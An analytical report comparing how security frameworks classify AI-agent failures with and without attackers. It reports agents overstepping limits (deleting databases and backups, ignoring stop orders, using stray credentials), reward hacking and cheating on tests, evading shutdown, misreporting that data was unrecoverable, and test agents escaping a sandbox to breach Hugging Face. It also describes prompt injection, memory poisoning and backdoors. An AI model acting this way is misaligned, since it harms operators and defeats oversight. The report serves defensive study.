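According to Invicti, the 2026 edition covers an LLM only as a component inside an application. Once the model becomes an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems, OWASP refers readers to its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

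Excessive agency is hard to classify as a risk of either components or actors. A model can have excessive agency only if it can call a tool or trigger an action, so this risk, ranked third on the list for components, applies mostly to models that are at least partly actors. OWASP deals with this by adding cross-references from excessive agency and unbounded consumption to the agentic list.

Mend.io suggests ignoring the names of the lists and asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. The shop's agent can call tools and write to the customer database. Even if it forgets everything between tasks, it can do enough damage that the shop should consult both lists.

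A diagram in the 2026 edition makes the component list look more focused on attackers than its definitions are. Eric describes it as three rings that show the part each risk plays in an attack. The outer ring holds ways for an attacker to get in, the middle ring holds amplifiers that make an intrusion worse, and the center holds the final impacts. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, with a dashed outline because it can belong to more than one ring. Eric's example of excessive agency as a way in is a tool that an attacker has already compromised.

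Monday's deletion is easy to trace on this diagram, from the planted email through the agent's unnecessary permission to the lost records. Thursday's deletion has no obvious starting point in the outer ring, because nobody was trying to get in. The agent had legitimate access and made a mistake while doing its job.

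## What does OWASP mean by a rogue agent?

OWASP has two further documents for models that can act on their own, and both include an entry on "rogue agents". OWASP's formal definitions describe malicious agents and agents that somebody has compromised, whereas in ordinary English a rogue agent is one that has escaped its owner's control for reasons of its own. However, several of OWASP's examples involve no attacker.

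### Misaligned agents and rogue agents as separate threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) is a taxonomy of 17 threats to agents, numbered T1 to T17. It first appeared in February 2025, and version 1.1 followed in December. It gives developers six questions for finding the threats that apply, such as whether the agent chooses its own steps or relies on stored memory. It describes threat modelling as analyzing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and most of its entries concern something an attacker does.

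The clearest exception is T7, "misaligned and deceptive behaviors". According to the summary table, this threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". An agent might misinterpret its goal, or deceive someone to help it finish the task. OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination by attributing the behavior to the model's reasoning and not just to random error.

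A few pages later, the longer description of T7 attributes it to attackers who exploit prompt injection or the model's tendency to get around constraints. But none of the five scenarios that follow mentions an attacker. In one, a stock-trading agent puts profit targets ahead of regulations and makes unauthorized trades. In another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down. A third agent claims to have a vision impairment so that it can hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. The other two are about insider trading and a military drone that treats an order to abort as an obstacle. The drone story is weak evidence, because the US Air Force officer who told it in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

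The advice on T7 is also inconsistent. The summary table recommends asking a person to confirm high-risk actions, which works whatever the cause. But the detailed playbook for T7 is meant to stop attackers from manipulating the agent's intent. It recommends tracking how often an agent tries to change its goals, since repeated attempts "could indicate manipulation". They could also indicate goal drift. An operator who followed the playbook would probably notice the drift, but might then waste time looking for an attacker.

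The name of T5, "cascading hallucination attacks", implies an attacker, although hallucinations don't need one. A model produces a false statement, the agent stores it in memory or relies on it when checking its own work, and later steps treat it as established. Agents that work together can also pass the error to one another. OWASP introduces the idea with an innocent mistake, in which one agent judges an anomalous financial transaction to be legitimate and other agents act on that judgment. But in all four scenarios under T5 itself, an attacker supplies the falsehood, such as a fake treatment guideline for a medical agent. A planted guideline isn't a hallucination, although it can spread in the same way.

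T13, "rogue agents in multi-agent systems", covers malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. OWASP says these agents can be introduced by adversaries or arise from compromised components. In one scenario, a rogue agent poses as the agent that approves payments and inserts fraudulent transactions. In another, a compromised agent puts an "infectious backdoor" into its reasoning, and the malicious logic spreads to other agents that read its output.

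The summary table therefore separates the two causes fairly well. An agent that cheats to meet its own target belongs under T7, and one that works for an attacker belongs under T13.

### The ten entries

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in the same month as version 1.1. OWASP (2025) developed it with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Entry numbers begin with ASI, which stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group responsible for the list.

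The table below sorts the entries by whether they need an attacker. It uses Sotiropoulos and colleagues' definitions, as quoted or paraphrased by Chris Hughes, a member of the list's review board.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent goal hijack | Someone redirects the agent's objectives or decisions | Needs an attacker |
| ASI02: Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | Either |
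| ASI03: Identity and privilege abuse | Delegated or inherited authority gives access that nobody intended | Either, though the definition suggests an attack |
| ASI04: Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's model, tool or plugin is malicious, or someone has tampered with it | Needs an attacker |
| ASI05: Unexpected code execution | Someone exploits the agent's ability to write or run code | Needs an attacker by definition |
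| ASI06: Memory and context poisoning | Someone plants false or malicious data in what the agent remembers or retrieves | Needs an attacker |
| ASI07: Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone intercepts, forges or alters messages between agents | Needs an attacker |
| ASI08: Cascading failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent | Either |
| ASI09: Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust an agent too much and act on its advice | Either |
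| ASI10: Rogue agents | The agent departs from its function or scope and acts harmfully | Mainly the agent's own conduct |

Two of these labels are debatable. The description of ASI05 starts with attackers, but Hughes reports that its examples include hallucinated code, which doesn't require an attacker. ASI09 covers "adversaries or misaligned designs" that exploit people's trust, so it allows for a failure without an attacker. But its definition ends with "for malicious purposes", which fits a badly designed agent poorly.

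### Tool misuse, privilege abuse and cascading failures

In the *Agentic AI* taxonomy, tool misuse happens when attackers manipulate an agent. ASI02 doesn't require an attacker. It applies whenever an agent stays within its authorized privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Its first example is deleting valuable data. Thursday's deletion at the shop fits this definition. Monday's does too, but it also belongs under ASI01 because the outsider's email redirected the agent's goal. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* likewise includes ambiguous instructions among the causes of tool misuse.

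The list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos, still explains ASI02 through an attack. The slide presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them and then sends the affected data outside the organisation. The command would be dangerous even without the attacker, because it doesn't specify how old a record has to be.

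Hughes lists several recommended controls for ASI02. Requiring approval for individual actions could stop a mistaken deletion as well as a malicious one. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, would keep either kind of deletion away from live data. Restricting outgoing traffic helps against the theft but not against the agent deleting records by mistake.

ASI03 concerns agents that act with authority they shouldn't have. Hughes summarizes it as the exploitation of trust and delegation to gain access, but in Sotiropoulos's account the problem begins by accident. Agents often reuse credentials they find in their memory or in a tool's response, even if nobody meant to pass them on. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service where developers store code. During a handoff, the token leaks to an agent that should have fewer rights. An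 attacker then sends this second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

The token had already leaked before the attacker arrived. If an honest user had asked the second agent to tidy up old repositories, the agent could have used the same token to delete the wrong one. Hughes reports that the Top 10 recommends limiting permissions to a single task, having them expire afterward, and checking authorization again for each action. These measures would help with or without an attacker.

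The definition of ASI08 covers both causes, since the first fault may be a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or poisoned memory. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent reports harmless network traffic as a coordinated attack, and other agents act on the alert by isolating networks and shutting down services. He leaves open whether the detection agent hallucinated the attack or somebody injected the alert, and the outage is the same either way. SC Media reports that symptoms include rapid spread, even between separate customers of a shared system, and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action.

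This is a better category than T5's "cascading hallucination attacks" because it is defined by how a fault spreads, not where it began. Engineers can limit the spread by isolating agents and checking an agent's output before other agents act on it. They need to know the cause only afterwards, to decide whether to correct the detection agent or find out who sent the false alert.

### Which agents count as rogue?

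The Top 10 defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that stray from their purpose or exceed their authority, and whose conduct towards the people or other agents around them is harmful, deceptive or parasitic. Hughes quotes the definition, and Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson from a company that sells security tools for developers, uses it almost word for word.

Other descriptions of the entry vary. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* repeats the text of the release candidate, which calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats". Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, mentions only compromised agents. Sotiropoulos, speaking a month after the release, described an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised". Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* emphasizes misalignment most, treating the entry as the list's umbrella category for misalignment,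 in which outside trickery is not the main problem.

These differences affect which incidents belong in the category. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarize ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and give the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. That case would not count under Auth0's version, because nobody had compromised the agent.

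PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by another security company, gives an even clearer example. An agent told to minimize costs deletes a company's production backups because that is the most effective way to save money. Costs fall, so the agent succeeds by the measure it was given, but the company may not discover the problem until it needs to restore data. This is reward hacking, which PointGuard AI lists with goal drift among the common patterns of ASI10.

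Nobody has compromised the cost-cutting agent, so it can meet the official definition only if it is "malicious". If "malicious" means intending harm, nothing shows that the agent qualifies. If it means only causing harm, the word is redundant, because the definition already requires the agent to act harmfully. "Misaligned or compromised" would fit the examples better.

The mismatch between the definition and some of the examples may have arisen because the Top 10's editors merged two older threats from *Agentic AI*, T7 and T13, and kept T13's wording. T13's description also opens with the phrase "malicious or compromised AI agents", and the rogue agents it describes serve attackers. The examples of self-directed conduct look more like T7.

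Replit's case is hard to classify even with a better definition. Sotiropoulos says that the agent hallucinated a maintenance task, but T7 distinguishes hallucination from misalignment. Concealing the deletion afterwards is closer to T7's idea of deception. *Agentic AI* instead puts the case under supply chain attacks, which it defines as adversaries compromising upstream components. Yet the causes it gives are weaknesses in how the agent was run, such as too little separation between test and production systems. Sotiropoulos and colleagues had described this version of the taxonomy as synchronized with the Top 10.

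### Judging an agent by what it does next

According to PointGuard AI, ASI10 covers the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started the divergence. Snyk explains the same rule by asking whether the system can still rely on the agent to follow its declared goals and constraints. Suppose a malicious document makes an agent send one confidential file to an outsider. The hijacking belongs under ASI01, but if the agent keeps sending files after somebody has removed the document, that continuing behavior belongs under ASI10.

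Under this rule, a successful hijacking does not automatically make an agent rogue, and an agent that strays without any intrusion can still count as one. The rule works less well for the cost-cutting agent, which may never have diverged from its declared goal. The company told it to reduce costs, and it did, but that goal omitted something the company cared about.

Snyk illustrates the rule with a fictional agent called Indexer, which catalogues documents from approved repositories. Indexer reads a planted page that resembles an internal memo. The page recommends broader coverage and says user engagement is the best sign of a document's value. Indexer never exceeds its technical permissions, but it starts following links to files outside the approved repositories, and other agents come to rely on its larger index. Because employees rarely open security advisories, Indexer ranks them so low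 that staff responding to an incident miss a warning about an active threat.

Snyk calls the page "poisoned", but a well-meaning colleague could have written every line quoted from it. The effects and the right first response would have been the same. Snyk recommends stopping the agent, revoking its credentials and keeping its memory and recent tool calls for investigators. A team can do this without knowing whether the page was an attack, so it makes sense to put both possibilities in one entry at this stage.

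The cause starts to matter when the team wants to put the agent back to work. If an attacker planted the memo, the team has to remove it, find other agents that read it and close the attacker's way in. The team could then restore a copy of Indexer from before the attack. Restoring an earlier copy of the cost-cutting agent would not help, because that copy has the same goal and the same permission to delete backups. The company has to change the goal, the permission or both.

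Some of Snyk's checks for returning an agent to service are better at finding tampering than at finding a bad goal. They include a fresh attestation, which is evidence that the agent is genuine, and a review of its components. The cost-cutting agent could pass both because nobody has altered it. Snyk also requires a person's approval, and that person might notice the bad goal.

Snyk separately recommends "behavioral attestation", in which the operator regularly checks that an agent is staying within its declared scope. The operator would list the agent's expected inputs, actions and outputs in a file called a manifest, and other software would block anything not listed. A good manifest could have stopped Indexer from reading unapproved files, whoever wrote the memo. It could also have protected the backups, but only if somebody had thought to exclude them. Snyk acknowledges that most teams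 have never written such a manifest.

One entry for both kinds of rogue agent is therefore adequate for deciding when to stop an agent, but not for deciding how to repair it. Snyk's comparison from finance shows how different the repair can be. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server running old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no attacker to remove, so the firm needed to correct its own software.

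### Least agency

The Top 10 also promotes "least agency", which is useful before anyone knows what will cause a failure. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and Auth0 explains least agency as a limit on how freely the agent can use that access without checking with a person.

The difference between least privilege and least agency matters when an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. If the cost-cutting agent only has to recommend savings, least privilege is enough, because the agent can work with read-only access. If the company also wants it to delete unneeded backups, the agent needs permission to delete. Least agency would then require the agent to propose a list of deletions and wait for approval. The company could still allow automatic deletion in simple cases, such as backups past a fixed expiry date.

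The idea isn't entirely new, since OWASP already counted excessive autonomy as one of the three root causes of excessive agency. To apply it, *Agentic AI* recommends granting access to a tool only when a task requires it and revoking the access immediately afterwards. It also recommends requiring explicit approval for financial, medical and administrative actions, and limiting how far an agent can adjust its own objectives. The document presents most of these measures as defences against manipulation, but they would also restrain an agent that nobody had manipulated.

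Their main drawback is that they take up human attention. T10 in the same taxonomy, "overwhelming human in the loop", covers attackers who flood reviewers with requests, as Microsoft's testers did. A large number of legitimate requests could have the same effect. OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals and saving people's attention for high-impact actions, but somebody then has to decide which actions are low-risk. The cost-cutting agent might describe its plan as "removing redundant storage", which sounds routine, so the system would have to judge the risk from the actual command, as with Microsoft's approval requests.

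## Where does the same failure land in different frameworks?

The cost-cutting agent deleted a company's backups to save money. Some summaries of OWASP's agentic list would call it a rogue agent. Microsoft has no entry with that name and would probably group the deletion with agents that put their objective ahead of safety. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems has no place for the deletion because there was no attacker.

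Six failures, none of which involves an attacker, make such differences easier to compare:

- An HR agent dismisses an employee after a manager asks it for advice on helping that employee.
- A storage agent deletes the existing entries in a database to make room for new ones.
- A table agent deletes a whole table because a user said "get rid of it" about one record.
- A cost-cutting agent deletes backups.
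- A fund agent, which should minimize carbon emissions, drifts over many steps towards buying the most profitable stocks.
- Five service agents each pay the same customer a sum within their own limits, and together they exceed a shared cap.

Microsoft invented the HR, storage and table agents as illustrations, and the cost-cutting agent comes from summaries of OWASP's list. The fund agent resembles those in simulations by Arike and colleagues, and the service agents resemble those in simulations by Ma and colleagues. All six cases were chosen to be hard to classify, so the number of gaps they expose doesn't indicate how many real failures go unrecorded.

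### Microsoft's taxonomy

Bryan and colleagues placed the HR, storage and table agents themselves, in three different entries. The other placements are inferences from their definitions.

The cost-cutting agent fits best with the storage agent, in the entry for agents that put their objective ahead of the safety of users "or other systems". Here the objective was saving money, and the other system was the backups. But the agent also did more than anyone expected, which is how Microsoft describes excessive agency. A tester could defend either classification, even though one is a safety failure and the other a security failure.

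Microsoft's taxonomy has no entry for the fund agent's failure. The closest is goal hijacking, which Microsoft added in 2026 because the first edition had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants the agent to pursue. The fund agent also ends up pursuing the wrong goal, but no attacker gave it that goal.

The service agents' failure has no entry either. Microsoft's entries on groups of agents concern malicious agents, jailbreaks, harmful language in messages and similar problems, and none covers harmless actions that add up to harm. One of Microsoft's newer controls could make this failure harder to notice. Microsoft recommends breaking a compound action into its parts before asking a person to approve it, which helps when one request hides several steps. With the service agents, a reviewer would see five reasonable payments but would need to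 see their total to notice the problem.

### OWASP's two lists

The HR, storage, table and cost-cutting agents all fit fairly easily under excessive agency, a category on OWASP's list for LLM applications. Each agent could do something its task didn't require, and OWASP's definition applies whatever the cause of the failure. The table agent also fits the misinformation category, because it used a wrong interpretation directly in a tool call.

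The fund agent and the service agents are harder cases because the first has to trade to do its job and the others have to pay customers. The fund agent lacked a check on its whole portfolio, and the service agents lacked one on the total they paid. OWASP counts unchecked high-impact actions as excessive autonomy, so both cases could go there, but a single $15 payment is hardly high-impact.

On the agentic list, tool misuse covers any agent that uses a permitted tool in an unintended way, which describes the HR, storage and table agents well. The cost-cutting agent fits more definitely under rogue agents. Aikido, a security company, gives "cost optimizers deleting backups" as an example of that category, as does PointGuard AI, which also includes goal drift. Palo Alto Networks mentions agents that collude, but the service agents fit the category only loosely because they didn't collude; each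 failed to check what the others had paid.

These placements depend on which summary the reader uses. According to Indusface, another security vendor, the rogue agents entry covers misalignment that develops "without any attacker involvement", so the cost-cutting agent and the fund agent would fit best there. The narrower summaries, which limit the entry to malicious or compromised agents, would probably exclude both cases.

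Another of Aikido's examples of a rogue agent is one that keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection. Under Indusface's reading, that agent doesn't belong in the category, because an attacker started the leak. Two companies using different readings could each report finding three rogue agents last year and have no type of incident in common.

### Catalogues of attacks

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts that in 2020 the company joined MITRE and 11 other organisations to produce the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became MITRE's ATLAS. The matrix kept the attacks that Microsoft had listed a year earlier but left out the accidents.

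According to Akto, which sells security tools for agents, people used ATLAS for its first several years almost entirely as a reference on attacks against models, such as poisoning their training data. ATLAS's coverage of agents has since grown faster than any other part. In October 2025 Zenity Labs contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, including stealing data by getting an agent to call its tools. MITRE has also added a technique for destroying data in the same way.

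The storage, table and cost-cutting agents all destroyed data by calling a tool. ATLAS has an entry for data destruction, but Zenity describes ATLAS as a catalogue of adversarial techniques, and the entry describes an adversary's action. An analyst with no better label could still apply it to the storage agent's deletion, and anyone who later counted the labels would count that deletion as an attack.

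Treating the agent itself as the adversary would be one way around this. MITRE's broad definition of an attacker would cover an agent that works around a restriction, but the label fits the HR agent poorly because that agent used only the access its owners had given it.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, leaves out all six cases because it classifies an attack by the stage of the machine-learning process it targets and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the misread "get rid of it", an analyst could fill in the stage but would have to leave the rest blank because there was no attacker.

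Neither omission is an error in a catalogue of attacks, but both become a problem when someone treats the catalogue as a general reference on what can go wrong. OWASP's *Agentic AI* taxonomy does something like this when it refers readers to other documents for "general threats" that aren't specific to agents. Its references include ATLAS and AI 100-2.

### Frameworks that make room for accidents

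NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drew the boundary differently in its January 2026 request for information on agent security. The request included harm by uncompromised models, so it covers the HR, storage, table and cost-cutting agents, each of which altered or destroyed records.

It probably doesn't cover the fund agent. The fund's records are accurate, its servers are running and no secret has leaked. The money is in the wrong stocks, but the agent had permission to buy them. The service agents' payments are similar. A lawyer might argue that any transaction that violates policy is an improper modification of the accounts, but then almost every bad business decision by an agent would be a security failure. The notice is also a list of topics on which NIST wanted comments, so it shows what the agency was willing to consider under security, not how it would classify an incident.

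Google avoids the question by classifying failures by what the agent does. Its published approach to agent security names two main risks, one of which is "rogue actions", meaning unintended, harmful or policy-violating behavior by an agent. Prompt injection can cause rogue actions, and so can misunderstanding. In Google's example of a misunderstanding, a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project and the agent picks the wrong Mike. The table agent's mistake about "it" is the same kind of error. Google therefore treats this kind of failure as a primary security risk, while Microsoft lists it under safety.

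The security company Trend Micro divides rogue AI into three types by cause. Malicious rogues are systems that attackers run for their own purposes, subverted rogues are other people's systems that attackers have redirected to their own ends, and accidental rogues result from human error or the limits of the technology. All six cases are accidental. Trend Micro also compared OWASP, ATLAS and a new repository of AI risks, and complained that none of them linked "causality with attack context". The comparison used OWASP's list for LLM applications and predates its list for agents, but the complaint still applies to most of what has come out since.

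That repository, from MIT, collects risks from published taxonomies and codes each one by subject, such as privacy or misinformation, and by cause. The cause codes record who or what caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. An attack and an accident can therefore have the same subject but different intent, a distinction most of the other frameworks don't make.

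The repository counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition is easy to apply to a thief but harder to apply to the cost-cutting agent. The agent expected the backups to disappear, since deleting them was its plan, but it may not have expected the company to suffer. Whether its act was intentional depends on whether the outcome is the deletion or the harm to the company. A coder who chooses "intentional" will group the agent with the thief, even though nobody wished the company harm.

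### The six cases side by side

In the table, "stated" means that the framework's own text, or a published summary of it, places that case or a very similar one in that category. All other placements are inferences from the framework's definitions.

| Framework | HR agent | Storage agent | Table agent | Cost-cutting agent | Fund agent | Service agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Excessive agency (stated) | Prioritization leading to user safety issues (stated) | Misinterpretation of instructions (stated) | Prioritization, or excessive agency | None | None |
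| OWASP, LLM applications | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Excessive agency, or misinformation | Excessive agency | Excessive agency, if nobody checks the trades | Excessive agency, if nothing checks the total |
| OWASP, agents | Tool misuse, or rogue agents | Tool misuse, or rogue agents | Tool misuse | Rogue agents (stated), or tool misuse | Rogue agents (stated) | Rogue agents, but only if they collude |
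| MITRE ATLAS | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| NIST request, January 2026 | Uncompromised model | Uncompromised model | Uncompromised model | Uncompromised model | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Google | Rogue actions | Rogue actions | Rogue actions (stated) | Rogue actions | Rogue actions | Doubtful, as no single payment is rogue |
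| Trend Micro | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| MIT | Conflicting goals, or lack of capability | Conflicting goals | Lack of capability | Conflicting goals | Conflicting goals | Multi-agent risks |

The service agents case is the hardest to place, because most of these frameworks describe something going wrong with one agent, and this failure can't be traced to any one agent. The case fits MIT's repository under its subject heading for risks that arise between agents. Trend Micro's accidental type also covers it, but that type is broad enough to cover nearly anything.

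Google's and Trend Micro's frameworks use broad categories that leave few cases out but provide little detail about any one of them. A developer who learns that an agent committed a rogue action still has to find out whether to clarify the request, remove a permission or change the goal. Microsoft's three entries for the HR, storage and table agents overlap, but they explain more about how the failures happen.

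### Why the frameworks disagree

NIST provides the best test because it produced two incompatible answers. AI 100-2 excludes all six cases, while the January 2026 request includes at least four. Both documents describe harm largely in terms of secrecy, correctness and availability, so a different view of what security protects can't explain the disagreement. Their different purposes can explain it, since AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks, while NIST used the request to ask what might go wrong with agents.

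Changing one fact in a case can also show what a framework sorts by. Suppose the storage agent deleted the same entries because an outsider had planted an instruction in a document. The harm is the same, but ATLAS and AI 100-2 now have entries for the case. Microsoft's classification changes from safety to security, under cross-domain prompt injection. OWASP's agentic list moves the case to goal hijack, and Trend Micro would call the agent subverted instead of accidental. Excessive agency and Google's label still apply. In MIT's repository, the record of who caused the harm changes, but the subject may not.

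So most of these frameworks, including Microsoft's, sort failures by cause. The type of harm explains much less about where they place a failure, since it was the same in both versions of the storage agent's deletion.

The definition of security still matters in borderline cases. It determines whether NIST's request covers the fund agent and the service agents, since an accident qualifies there only if it damages one of the three protected properties. Purpose and definition are also hard to separate in some documents, because people who think security requires an adversary tend to write catalogues of attacks. NIST's two documents suggest that purpose can have its own effect, but they are a small sample from a single agency.

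### Crosswalks

Companies usually use more than one framework, so several organisations publish crosswalks, which link entries in one framework to entries or controls in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 entries from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

A link between a risk and a control usually holds whether or not an attacker caused the harm. For example, a link from excessive agency to a rule about permissions is accurate in both cases. The same is true of much of OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a two-way mapping between the agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. It identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or wider requirements, including containing agents while they run and monitoring their architecture, neither of which depends on an attacker.

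People still tend to explain such controls by describing attacks. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement of its 2026 list, Steve Wilson recommended assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", and Michael Bargury spoke of containing what "a fooled agent" can reach. Only Wilson's wording covers an agent that fails without being fooled, as the storage agent did.

Links between failures are less reliable than links to controls. *Agentic AI*, from OWASP, connects excessive agency to three of its threats: tool misuse, privilege compromise, and rogue agents in multi-agent systems. As described there, all three require an attacker or a compromised agent, although excessive agency doesn't. The description of the threat that best fits the HR agent, misaligned and deceptive behaviors, has no link to excessive agency. A reader who starts with the dismissal and follows the cross-references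 will therefore read about three kinds of attack that didn't happen.

The document also links misinformation to "cascading hallucination attacks", so a reader looking up an ordinary model error finds a page of scenarios in which somebody planted the falsehood. The closest description of the fund agent's behavior is also in an attack scenario, where an attacker adds small sub-goals to an agent's plan and causes "a gradual drift from its original objectives" while the reasoning still looks sound.

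Crosswalks to ATLAS are the most likely to hide the cause of a failure, because everything they map to is an adversary's technique. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide by jinnu92, maps all 30 entries from three OWASP lists to ATLAS and to NIST's risk management framework, and calls the combination "a complete picture". The guide attributes differences between overlapping entries on different lists to the layer of technology involved, such as a standalone application or an agent. It doesn't mention that one entry may include accidents when its counterpart doesn't. A link from rogue agents to any ATLAS technique is wrong for the cost-cutting agent, though it may be right for an agent that somebody has compromised.

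Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* is an earlier, smaller version of OWASP's crosswalk, with 41 entries from three lists. It includes a database of 50 incidents, with the architectural layer where each one began, spread, did harm and escaped detection. The field for where an incident began is labelled "where attack starts", so a person recording the table agent's mistake would have to leave it empty or enter the user's honest request as the start of an attack.

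The crosswalk lets a company score its own coverage. The top tier, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence from testing tools or compliance reports for at least 20 of the 41 entries. The automated tests that Guilherme Junior itemizes are mostly simulated attacks. Excessive agency appears in two stages of one such attack, and rogue agents don't appear in any of the itemized tests, though separate written test cases cover every entry on the agentic list. Because a company can choose which entries to support with evidence, it could reach the top tier without ever giving its agent an ambiguous request from an honest user.

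Academic comparisons can also miss the difference between attacks and failures with no attacker. Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's list for LLM applications and found substantial but uneven agreement. They describe three kinds of gap: OWASP categories that rarely appear in ATLAS, weaknesses specific to one kind of input or output, and adversary preparations that OWASP doesn't cover. Some categories may be rare in ATLAS because their typical failures have no attacker. Because the study starts from a collection of attacks, it can't show whether this is the reason or whether, for example, attackers have little interest in those weaknesses.

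Crosswalk editors could fix most of this by adding a column that states whether each link still holds when nobody attacked the system. The link from excessive agency to least privilege would still hold, but the link from excessive agency to an ATLAS technique for destroying data would not. An investigator who finds that data has been deleted, and has no reason to suspect an attacker, would then know not to follow the second link.

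## What have real incidents without an attacker looked like?

Since mid-2025, real agents have done damage comparable to that done by Microsoft's hypothetical HR, storage and table agents. Some harmed the person or company they worked for, as the shop's agent did on Thursday. Others broke into organisations unrelated to their task. The break-ins are harder to describe because the victim experiences an intrusion that no person intended.

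### Agents that damaged their own operators

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which could change both the code and the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, it then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

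Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with an agent running on OpenClaw. She asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and Yue believes the agent lost the instruction to wait when it compressed its record of the task. It started deleting messages and ignored her orders to stop, sent from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to shut it down. If her diagnosis is right, this is a real-world example of the compaction problem that *The Horizon Gap* describes.

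In both cases, the only barrier was an instruction, which Saltzer and Schroeder would not have counted as protection.

In March 2026, The Information reported a third incident, which took place inside Meta. An engineer asked an agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, and the colleague followed its advice. For about two hours, employees could see company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. The agent's only unauthorized action was posting the reply. Restricting its access to the data would not have prevented the exposure, because a person made the change that caused it.

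PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The agent, which ran on Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realized that it could also delete storage. At first, the newest copy he could find was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

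The main evidence that nobody attacked these four agents is that the operators described what they had asked for and what the agent did, and none reported a planted instruction. This is reasonably convincing when a few visible steps lead from an ordinary request to the damage. The agents' own explanations, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, add little because a model can produce a plausible explanation for its conduct whether or not it is true.

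### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that somebody had broken into part of its production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an "autonomous AI agent system" that had stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved. It called the operator an attacker and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

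Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other, but they found ways to get both through an internal server they could use to install software packages.

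OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating as a primary cause of the incident. Agents that were stuck on the test searched other companies' systems for the answers. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

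Most of the agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face for days. They had read a public version of the test's grader, which also checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw, and they were trying to meet that requirement. OpenAI's internal version didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents also harmed their operator, OpenAI, first by causing an outage on the package server and later by gaining administrator control of a research cluster.

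OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The agents began communicating on May 12, when one left a note on the package server asking for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and saw that agents were accessing the internet, which was forbidden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

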